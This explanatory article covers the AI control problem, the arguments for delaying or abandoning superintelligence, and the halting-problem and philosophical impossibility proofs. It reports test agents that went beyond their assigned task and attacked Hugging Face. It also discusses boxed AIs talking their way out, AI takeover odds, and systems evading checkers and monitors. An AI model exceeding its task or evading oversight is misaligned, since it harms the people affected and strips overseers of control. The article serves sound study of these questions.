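# Delaying or abandoning advanced AI if it cannot be controlled

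## The control problem and the two arguments built on it

The control problem is how to ensure that an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than its builders does what they intend and nothing disastrous. Nobody has a solution that the field accepts. Some people conclude that the world should delay advanced AI until there is one. Others think that humans will never find one, and conclude that the world should give up building such systems. The two arguments have different premises, but people often conflate them in public debate.

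### AGI, superintelligence and the question of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks, which Scientific American says include language, mathematics, reasoning and creativity. A superintelligence far outperforms the best humans at most of these tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because designing AI is an intellectual task. An AGI could help build a better successor, which could help build a better one still, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He thought the first superintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

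People already use machines that outperform them at particular tasks, mostly without trouble. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program, which is fully controllable in every sense and whose source code an engineer can verify. To control an ordinary machine, people must be able to foresee what it will do, judge whether it has done well, and switch it off. All of this becomes harder when the machine plans better than its overseers. In 1993, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.

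Economists study a milder version of this, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer cannot fully monitor a worker whose interests differ from the employer's. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay from mid-2026, calls superintelligence the ultimate case of it. Unlike employers, who hire workers with the motives they already have, AI builders have some say over what their systems pursue, an advantage the comparison leaves out. The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, consider this the key human advantage, because greater intelligence is no threat in a system that only tries to help.

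The exact wording of the control problem matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term common, defined it as the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do. *Don’t worry about superintelligence* quotes this definition before arguing that Bostrom's alarm is misplaced. Yampolskiy asks how humanity can stay safely in control while still benefiting from a superior intelligence. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, asks how humans could control an AI "arbitrarily", which is much harder than avoiding disaster. A proof that nobody can meet Rudnick's demand might not show that Bostrom's problem is unsolvable.

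"Control" itself is also ambiguous. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control the car halts at once, in the middle of the motorway if need be.
- Under implicit control it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control it waits for no order at all, and stops at a gym because it has worked out that the passenger could use the exercise.

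The passenger gives up a little more authority at each step, and in the last case the car makes the decisions. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety but not both, because human orders can be foolish or malicious, and a machine that overrides them has taken control. This is a strict standard for safe control, and an ordinary car would not meet it either, because it also obeys foolish or malicious drivers.

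### Limiting what a system can do, shaping what it wants

Bostrom divided the possible solutions into two types, and most later writers have kept this division. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) describes them as capability control, which limits the system so that it cannot threaten people whatever its motives, and motivation selection, which tries to give it benevolent or at least harmless motives.

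Capability control includes boxing (running the system on an isolated computer with few channels to the outside), stunting (restricting its intelligence or information), tripwires (tests that shut the system down when they detect something suspicious) and incentives (arranging its surroundings so that good behaviour is rewarded). These methods are easy to understand, but they all make the system less useful. A system that can only answer typed questions is safer than one with a bank account and an internet connection, but it can also do less. The methods probably become less effective as the system improves, since a more capable system is better at finding ways around them. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that they are temporary measures at best.

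*Motivation selection method* lists four variants of motivation selection in Bostrom's scheme. Direct specification means writing down the rules or goals outright. Domesticity means giving the system modest goals, so that it has no reason to do much in the world. Indirect normativity means specifying a process by which the system works out what it ought to value, such as what people would want if they had thought about the matter long and hard. Augmentation means starting from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and making it more intelligent.

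Most current work on shaping an AI's motives is called alignment, which means giving the AI goals that match what its builders or humanity want. Alignment is one approach to the control problem, but it may not solve all of it. In a November 2026 essay, the heads of the AI company OpenAI argued that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understand its decisions, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

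According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom held that either kind of method must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the system could have a decisive advantage over people. Yampolskiy likewise thinks that humanity gets several tries at the easier versions of the problem and only one at the hardest. Much of the case for delay depends on these claims, because if they are right, the usual way of making technology safe, by watching it fail and repairing it, stops working when it matters most.

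### What "unsolvable" can mean

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the control problem, noticed that he had been using the word "impossible" loosely. It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that", and he had only ever meant the second. People who say that control is unsolvable may be making any of at least four different claims.

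*Unsolvable in principle* means that no possible agent could solve the problem, even with unlimited time. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is an example from mathematics. Rudnick's title makes this claim about control, and so does *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Some versions draw on the halting problem, a proven limit on what computer programs can work out about other programs. The claim is very strong. As Yudkowsky pointed out in a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, it covers every mind anyone could design, so one counterexample would refute it.

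*Unsolvable by humans* means beyond unaided human ability, though perhaps not beyond enhanced humans or other AIs. Designing a suspension bridge, for example, is beyond chimpanzees but not humans. Whether the control problem is unsolvable in this sense depends on human brains and institutions, so mathematics alone is unlikely to settle the question.

*Unsolved in time* means that a solution exists but, at the present pace, superintelligence will arrive before anyone finds it. Yudkowsky thought this more likely than human impossibility. He wrote that, given 200 years and no penalty for failed attempts, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem.

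*No guarantee of perfect safety* is the weakest claim. People fly even though no engineer can promise that an airliner will never crash. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, accepts the claim for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero but that the right choices can make them very small. Yampolskiy largely agrees that perfect safety is out of reach, and thinks the best people can hope for is "Safer AI" that is never 100 per cent safe. But he denies that this is enough, arguing that where human extinction is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". They disagree about whether partial control, meaning control that works often or for some systems but could still fail, is worth having.

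Writers easily slip from one of these claims to another. *On Controllability of AI* says in its introduction that the control problem is not solvable, and a page later that nobody knows the problem's status with any confidence. In a later article in the magazine Nautilus, Yampolskiy and a co-author divide problems into solvable, partially solvable, unsolvable and undecidable ones, and say they believe that control of a self-improving AI has no solution. To identify which claim a writer is making, a reader can ask what would refute it. A working method found next year would refute the first three claims but not the fourth, because a method can work very well and still carry no guarantee.

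Some of the claims also contradict each other. Anyone who says the solution will come too late assumes that a solution exists, so they cannot also claim that the problem is unsolvable in principle.

### Slowing, pausing, prohibiting, abandoning

Proposals for what to do differ just as much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slowing development so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up with what the models can do. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this inadequate. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop the car but instead offers to slow down a little.

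A pause stops a defined kind of development until a set date or until a condition is met. The release condition specifies what must be true for development to resume, and its wording matters a great deal. Some schemes combine slowing with small conditional pauses. For example, NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints that would stop further development of a model once it reached a set level of capability, until its developer produced evidence of particular safety properties.

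An open-ended prohibition has no end date, but it may include a condition for lifting it. In October 2025, more than 850 public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is significant public support and a scientific consensus that people can build and control it safely, according to the Romanian news report *Peste 850 de oameni de știință cer interzicerea dezvoltării superinteligenţei artificiale*.

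Abandonment means stopping work on AGI or superintelligence with no expectation of resuming. Older texts call it relinquishment. It need not cover all AI. A society could give up superintelligence and still keep translation software and protein models.

Delay is a general term for any policy that postpones advanced AI with the expectation that it will still arrive, including slowing and pausing. A prohibition can be either delay or abandonment. The ban in the 2025 statement is a long delay if researchers can one day meet the condition for lifting it, but it amounts to abandonment if control is unsolvable, whatever the signatories intended.

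### The two arguments

The delay argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody at present knows how to control a superintelligence.
2. More time would make it likelier that someone finds out before anyone builds one.
3. Building one before then risks catastrophe.
4. Therefore the world should delay building one.

The abandonment argument has a similar shape and different contents.

1. Humans cannot solve the control problem.
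2. A superintelligence that nobody controls would be catastrophic.
3. Nothing short of not building one avoids that catastrophe.
4. Therefore the world should abandon the attempt.

Published arguments rarely fit either form exactly. Persuasion's essay calls an international prohibition the only solution, because there is "no technical solution in sight". Taken literally, that reason supports a ban only until one is in sight. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His disagreement with the abandonment argument is therefore largely about its first premise.

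The question matters in December 2026 because AI systems have begun to do part of the work of building their successors, and some have already escaped their developers' control on a small scale. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their assigned task and attacked the company Hugging Face. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Business Standard reported. Leading developers now publicly accept some form of the delay argument, so its details matter in practice.

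### Which evidence bears on which premise

Experiments on current models, and incidents like the one in July, are mainly evidence about whether the control problem is unsolved today. They are much weaker evidence about whether it is unsolvable, because the next method might work however many have failed. The claim that humans *cannot* solve the problem has to be judged mainly on mathematical proof and philosophical argument about the limits of a weaker mind overseeing a stronger one. Experiments can still count against that claim if control methods keep working as the gap between overseer and system widens.

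Whether more time would help depends on whether safety research can advance through theory or only by studying the most capable models, which a pause might put out of reach. An impossibility proof would count heavily against the premise that more time would help. It would therefore weaken the case for delay as a way to find a solution, but strengthen the case for abandonment. It could also make a halt easier to agree on. Christiano made this point years before his lectures, in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes. He said that nobody wants to build an unaligned AI, so knowing that alignment was impossible would help people coordinate on not building one.

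The evidence that an uncontrolled system would be dangerous consists of expert estimates and arguments about what such a system would do. The abandonment argument as stated requires near certainty of danger, whereas the delay argument requires only a serious risk. Even Yampolskiy writes that losing control need not mean an existential risk, only that people are no longer in charge. *Don’t worry about superintelligence* disputes the danger premise in both arguments. It holds that people should proceed on the assumption that they will solve the control problem, and should not let fear of very improbable outcomes delay the benefits.

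The widest range of evidence bears on the premise that not building AGI is the only adequate option. That premise fails if partial control is good enough, or if people can build weaker systems that stay under control, still count as AGI, and provide most of what they want. Both conclusions also depend on what the world loses by waiting and whether anyone could enforce a halt, though neither argument includes these among its premises. Economic models address the losses from waiting, while the history of other technologies and the practicalities of verification bear on enforcement.

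## Mathematical proofs about whether advanced AI can be controlled

A proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would be the strongest possible support for abandoning advanced AI, and several authors say they have one. Nearly all of their proofs are based on the halting problem, a 1930s result about computer programs. The result is undisputed, but researchers disagree about how much it implies for AI.

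### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a number below zero. For other programs, it is much harder to tell whether they will finish. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and carries out its last instruction only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, so nobody knows whether the program will ever reach that instruction.

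The halting problem is to find a general procedure that can determine, correctly and in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such a procedure, called Halts, a programmer could use it to write a second program, called Contrary. Contrary would take the text of any program and use Halts to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If the answer was "stops", Contrary would loop for ever, and if the answer was "runs for ever", it would stop. Given its own text, Contrary would therefore do the opposite of what Halts predicted. Halts would be wrong about Contrary,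 so it cannot exist.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no procedure answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. Many individual instances may still be easy. For example, a program that only adds two numbers clearly stops, even though no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues turned this into a proof about dangerous machines in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), which had circulated as a preprint since 2016.

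1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether running the one on the other would harm humans. Controlling a machine would then be simple, because a guard could block whatever Harm flagged and allow the rest.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and runs T on I in isolation, where T can affect nothing outside. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to a routine that harms humans.
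3. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops on I, and does none if T runs for ever.
4. So anyone who wanted to know whether T stops on I could apply Harm to HaltHarm and read off the answer. That would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound, and it assumes, much in the builders' favor, that somebody has already defined harm exactly in a programming language. It applies to every checker that works by computation, including a superintelligent one, so handing the problem to a better AI would not solve it.

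To extend the theorem from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that its language must include at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. Most objections are to this extension of the theorem.

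"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" reaches a milder conclusion than its title suggests. It says that in practice people would at best face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. Billions of programs already run without any formal guarantee of safety. For example, nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. The paper expresses doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but says that computability theory cannot settle the question.

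### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. He showed that any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

The argument is the same as for HaltHarm, with the harmful routine replaced by another program, Q. For any property of behaviour, suppose that Q has it and that a program which runs for ever without doing anything visible lacks it (if the silent program has the property, the argument works the other way round). A new program can then be built that silently runs T on I and, if T finishes, behaves exactly like Q. This program has the property exactly when T halts, so a test for the property would also be a test for halting.

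The theorem does not apply to rules about a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of checking that a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is easy. But safety depends on what a system does, and many different texts produce the same behaviour. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that adding states a machine never reaches yields infinitely many machines that compute the same thing.

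Rice's theorem applies to harmless properties as well as dangerous ones. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves list the "password checker problem", which is to decide whether a program accepts exactly one input. No procedure can do this for every program, yet people routinely write password checkers that work.

### What the theorem leaves open

The hypothetical Harm procedure has to cover every program, always finish, and never make a mistake. The theorem shows that no procedure can do all three, but it does not rule out procedures that meet only some of these requirements.

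Jaime Sevilla and John Burden argue in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write programs to be easier to check, and researchers have formally verified that an operating system meets its specification. Sevilla and Burden add that people could design a superintelligence that does not run arbitrary programs. It is unclear why it would need that ability to solve the problems people want solved, since those problems are not arbitrary.

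In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the example of a calculator. Someone could write a program that behaves like a calculator only if some other program halts, so no procedure can determine for every program whether it is a calculator. They write that this "hardly infringes on the development of reliable calculators". If the 2021 argument blocked research into safe AI, it would also block research into reliable software of every kind.

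Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of program, such as those used in train scheduling, but think it cannot help with superintelligence. To help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, they think, such a machine would have to be written in a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The point about sensors and the state of the world is serious, but the point about the language is weak, because engineers also write calculators in general-purpose languages, and this doesn't make the calculators harder to check.

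Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think that the calculator settles the matter either. A highly intelligent system, they argue, could plausibly simulate any program at all, at least if it could use its surroundings to store data, and they cite a 2023 result by Dale Schuurmans that language models with added memory already can. Such a system may fall outside every class that a checker could handle. And since the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a system is safe, the builders have to show how to make something highly intelligent that does not have this ability. Nobody currently knows how. (Their essay goes on to a different argument, that no intelligent system can predict its own deliberations, which is philosophical.)

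This counter-reply needs a qualification, because the ability to run any computation does not by itself make a system uncheckable. In HaltHarm, T can be any program, and the harm comes only from the routine that runs after it. Without that routine, the system could still run any program but would be plainly harmless. The checker fails when unlimited computation is combined with a harmful action that depends on the result. That combination is hard to avoid for an AI agent with an internet connection. Sending an email may be harmless or disastrous depending on what it says, so nobody can simply delete the harmful instructions. In that case, the difficulty lies at least as much in defining harm as in the halting problem.

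Who should bear the burden of proof is a separate question that can't be settled by a theorem. Few people would demand a proof from a calculator's maker, because a faulty calculator does little damage. The demand is more reasonable for a system that could kill everyone. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say explicitly that the halting argument does not mean alignment research must fail. In their view, it shows only that no solution will work for AI systems in general.

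### Cautious checkers and time limits

A checker that may reject safe programs has a much easier task than one that must judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle works out what the first kind of checker can and cannot guarantee. In his model, an AI writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. "Opening the safe" stands for the forbidden act.

A finite record can prove that a program has opened the safe, but no record can prove that a program never will, and no method can prove this for every program that never opens it. For two other rules, that the output must not depend on a secret and that every request must eventually get an answer, he proves that no method can confirm every violation either.

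The gatekeeper can still limit itself to programs whose safety it can check, as some real systems do. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its own safety, and a machine admits the program only if the proof passes its check.

Any reliable set of rules rejects some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program searches for evidence that the rules admit it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Reliable rules can never admit it, because it would then open the safe. It therefore never opens the safe, yet the rules reject it. That program has no practical use, but crude lists also reject more ordinary safe programs. On small finite models, where he could classify every case exactly, the simplest safety list admitted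 71.9% of the permitted models with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. If the share rejected keeps growing with size, a cautious checker might reject every AI capable enough to be useful. These were toy models and a deliberately crude list, so the results are weak evidence of how well a better list would do.

Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, so if it has run for 2<sup>m</sup> steps without opening the safe, it must have repeated a state and will never open it. But even for 300 bits, about the length of a short sentence, 2<sup>300</sup> is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this check would take too long to run.

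With a shorter limit, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in every case, even by reading the program. A program can contain a copy of the checker, apply it to its own text, and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers well before the limit is wrong about a program built this way. He tested eight checkers against programs built to defeat them, and only the one that used all the available time was right.

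*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has a similar pair of results for corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts human correction. No procedure can determine for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility, but violations can be checked for efficiently over a fixed and limited number of steps (a "decidable island"). An agent could pass such a check and misbehave right after the last step it covers.

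Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to see how often ordinary programs are unsafe. Only 1.6% were, and most of those could be detected quickly. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs, whatever the program's length. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is good news for ordinary software but less so for AI, because the worry about superintelligence is that it might work against its checkers.

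Allowing the checker occasional mistakes helps less than one might expect. Pérez-Acle shows that a randomised checker with at least a two-thirds chance of being right about *every* program could be turned into one that is always right, which is impossible. So the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues mention must be an average over some collection of programs. It could be tiny for the programs people normally write but large for those a hostile AI would choose.

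### Yampolskiy's case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most sweeping claim, that the control problem provably has no solution. His 2020 preprint and its journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), contain one short proof, several arguments and a large collection of other people's opinions, and these deserve different amounts of weight.

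The proof concerns explicit control, in which an AI obeys orders literally, like a car that halts on the motorway when told to stop. If an AI under explicit control is given the order "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying the order and obeys by disobeying it. Yampolskiy argues that the AI is not under control in either case. He compares the order to Gödel's sentence, which a formal system can neither prove nor refute.

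The argument is valid, but it shows only that nothing can follow every possible order, because some orders contradict themselves. A perfectly loyal human servant would fail in the same way. If an AI replied that such an order made no sense and waited for another, its builders would have no reason to worry.

Yampolskiy offers a philosophical argument against delegated control, where the machine makes the decisions. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy calls present-day humanity H0 and this improved version H10000000. He argues that an AI serving H10000000 would come into conflict with H0, and could resolve the conflict only by replacing or rewiring the people who exist now. Although the notation makes the argument look mathematical, it depends on the disputable premise that people would never accept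 the values of their wiser selves.

Yampolskiy gives no separate proof against the remaining two types, implicit and aligned control, which are closest to what most builders want. He describes them as compromises between the two extremes, each trading some safety for some control and guaranteeing neither.

He also argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend money on it, and that nobody has shown this for AI control, even in principle. He is right that nobody has shown it, but most engineering proceeds without such a proof, and he finds the same lack of rigour among those who say that control is impossible.

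Yampolskiy quotes much of the rest from other writers. One of them, Baumann, puts the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at 80 to 90%, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell considers a good enough solution "feasible but not easy". But an unnamed writer gives humanity about a 1% chance of solving the problem within 20 years. Yampolskiy also reprints a "theorem" that the global control problem has no solution, because someone could strip the safety features from a verified AI and spread copies of it, or invent an unsafe one independently. The argument would hold even if the control problem were solved for every AI whose builders wanted to control it.

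Finally, he borrows impossibility results from other fields, and admits that quoting them in extracts involves some cherry-picking. One is the good regulator theorem of 1970, which holds that any regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. He reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control one. However, the theorem describes ideal regulators, and the extract he quotes does not cover ones that are merely good enough. He also says that a solution to the control problem would mean several established results are wrong. This would follow only if controlling an AI required solving those problems in their most general form, and the calculator example shows why that isn't necessary.

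His arguments also concern the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that a solution for this case would cover the easier ones. But a failure in the hardest case would not show whether an AGI that cannot rewrite itself can be controlled.

A stricter formal obstacle applies to self-improving AI. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider describes an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which must design its own successor and takes only actions that it can prove will have good consequences. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true, so Deep Thought 1.0 cannot fully prove that a more powerful successor, reasoning in the same way, will be reliable. This rules out a chain of perfect proofs, but there can still be good evidence that a successor is reliable. Haider accepts all the impossibility results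 and still recommends imperfect containment.

### From "not 100% safe" to "not safe enough"

Yampolskiy's main claim is that safety and control cannot both be achieved "with 100% certainty". He then rejects partial safety as well, but no theorem supports this step, and he does not hold to it consistently. In the same article he allows that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

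A better argument for worrying about partial control is that small risks add up. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that at large scale even rare failures can accumulate into a substantial risk. If a system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over a century would be about 63%. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. The long-term risk therefore depends heavily on whether people could keep reducing the yearly risk, which none of the theorems addresses.

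### Recent results on each side

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and Großmann reviews several newer proofs that deal with these directly. The halting problem does not arise for a feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops. But Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether such a network meets a given alignment requirement on every possible input is NP-hard, which means that in the worst cases the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Agarwal also shows that the question is undecidable for architectures that can run any program, and that a finite number of tests cannot in general certify good behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

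Filters are a common defence against misuse. Ball and colleagues (2026) construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This result is closer to practice than the halting proofs, although it concerns models built to defeat filters.

Großmann argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, though people can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. This claim is narrower than his title, which says that alignment is not solvable. He says the hardness results are about worst cases and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Logistics companies routinely find good solutions to NP-hard routing problems because the problems they face are seldom worst cases.

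*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims five separate "pillars of impossibility", one of which is that safe policies have measure zero. Taken alone, this means that a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. Working calculators are also extremely rare among random programs, but engineers can write them because they don't pick programs at random. Training isn't a random search either, though it gives developers much less control over the result than writing a calculator does.

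*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* adds that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any formal framework for reasoning about sufficiently general AI will leave some safe systems that cannot be proved safe within it. Other systems could still be provably safe, and a builder could choose one of those. The main question is whether any provably safe system would be capable enough to count as AGI.

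Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) present the most direct positive result in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and propose building alignment in from the start. If engineers assemble a system from operations already proved to be aligned, and ensure that it always halts, they know it is aligned without testing it. The guarantee is only as good as the definition of alignment used in the proofs. Companies also build AI very differently at present, by training large networks and then trying to find out what the networks have learned.

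A proof that control is impossible would have to show more than any of these results do. In a passage Yampolskiy reprints, Yudkowsky says it would have to show that an AI cannot modify itself many times while keeping its goals knowably stable, with a low total probability of failure. It would also have to show that programmers cannot tie the AI's decisions to the outcomes they chose, again with a low total probability of failure. The halting proofs do not meet this standard because they are about certainty. Yampolskiy also searched the literature for a rigorous argument that control is possible and did not find one.

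## Philosophical arguments that humans cannot control a superior intelligence

The halting proofs apply to clever and stupid programs alike, so they do not depend on a superintelligence being cleverer than its overseers, which is what worries most people about it. Three other arguments try to show that control fails for reasons more specific to advanced AI. Rudnick argues from the definition of superintelligence, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum from the nature of deliberation, and the systems theorist Forrest Landry from the physical needs of machines. None of these arguments is a mathematical proof, so their strength depends on their premises.

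### Rudnick's argument from the definition of superintelligence

Several well-known writers had already called intelligence uncontrollable. Rudnick cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought so outright, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that nobody could punish a digital mind for breaking a promise, because it could keep copies of itself elsewhere. In Rudnick's view none of them showed that control is impossible, and he tries to supply the missing proof. His ten steps reduce to four:

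1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who solves the control problem can limit what a superintelligence does.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So a human who solved the control problem would be at least as intelligent as a superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

Rudnick means that controlling a superior intelligence is logically impossible, like being a married bachelor, so one coherent scenario in which a human controls such an intelligence would refute his claim.

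Rudnick's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that only an equal can limit a superintelligence, which is not true by definition. He gives a counterexample to the general version of this claim. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* invades an ant's muscles and makes it climb and bite into a leaf, where the fungus grows out of its body and infects more ants. The fungus controls the ant despite being less intelligent. Rudnick replies that his premise covers only superintelligences, which no fungus has limited. He suggests there may be a threshold of intelligence above which only an equally intelligent being can impose limits, but admits he does not know why there would be one.

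Narrowing the premise avoids the ant counterexample, but it also removes the most natural reason for believing the premise. If less intelligent things can limit more intelligent ones elsewhere in nature, Rudnick needs a special reason to think superintelligence is different.

In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played an AI locked in a box, in a typed conversation with a person who would receive $10 for keeping him there. Both times, the other person let him out. This shows that people can be bad gatekeepers, but not that every arrangement would fail, because a gatekeeper who has no means of opening the box cannot be talked into opening it.

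Rudnick's other reason is an analogy with chess. No human can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game, and he sees control as a similar game played over the whole world. He allows that a human might win an unfair game, with days to think about each move against the machine's minutes, or with help from a stronger computer. But he says the only rules in the real world are the laws of physics, which neither side can break, and concludes that intelligence alone decides the contest. This doesn't follow, because the laws of physics allow unfair advantages such as extra thinking time, a stronger helper or an opponent that starts without its queen. The builders of a superintelligence choose its starting position, and they can make it as unfair as they know how. Whether they could make it unfair enough is a practical question that can't be settled by definition.

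### Goals set in advance, and consent

People might also limit a superintelligence without having to outwit it. Rudnick considers two ways this could happen.

The builders could give the system a goal early on, while it is no smarter than they are, and it could keep that goal as it improved. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse to press a button that would make him stop wanting to be peaceful, because he would judge the choice by his current values. An AI that valued human happiness would likewise see a change of goal as a loss.

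Alternatively, a superintelligence might consent. If a very fast computer simulated a human brain, someone could ask the resulting mind not to harm people, and it might agree.

Rudnick responds by revising his premise to count only "significant" limits, which would not exist without human intervention and which last as long as the superintelligence does. The first condition excludes trivial limits such as the speed of light. He uses the second condition to answer the two counterexamples, in which the limit might not last. A cosmic ray could flip a bit in the system's memory and change its goal, just as brain damage could have changed Gandhi's mind about the button. A system that consents today could withdraw its consent tomorrow.

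The reply does not distinguish between a limit that lasts and a limit that is certain to last. If a limit only has to last, then a goal that happened to survive for the system's whole existence would be significant. Such a goal is possible, and one possible case is enough to refute a claim of logical impossibility.

If a limit must be certain to last, early goals and consent both fail to provide one, but so does every other method, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit however clever the overseer is. Yet Rudnick says that a still greater intelligence could control an ordinary superintelligence by pre-empting its defences as easily as it would pre-empt ours. If certainty were the standard, that greater intelligence would fail too, and the impossibility of control would not depend on who is more intelligent.

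The reply therefore succeeds mainly by redefining control. Rudnick starts from Bostrom's question of how a project's sponsor can ensure that a superintelligence realises the sponsor's goals, and setting a durable goal early would be a good answer. He has a fair point about the word "ensure", since few people would accept a safeguard against extinction that could lapse at any moment. But that point is about how reliable control must be, and it does not show that a weaker mind cannot control a stronger one.

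Permanent limits may not even be desirable. Rudnick repeats a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and give it their own values. Their descendants might never have come to see slavery as wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that an AI's values should be able to develop, as human values do.

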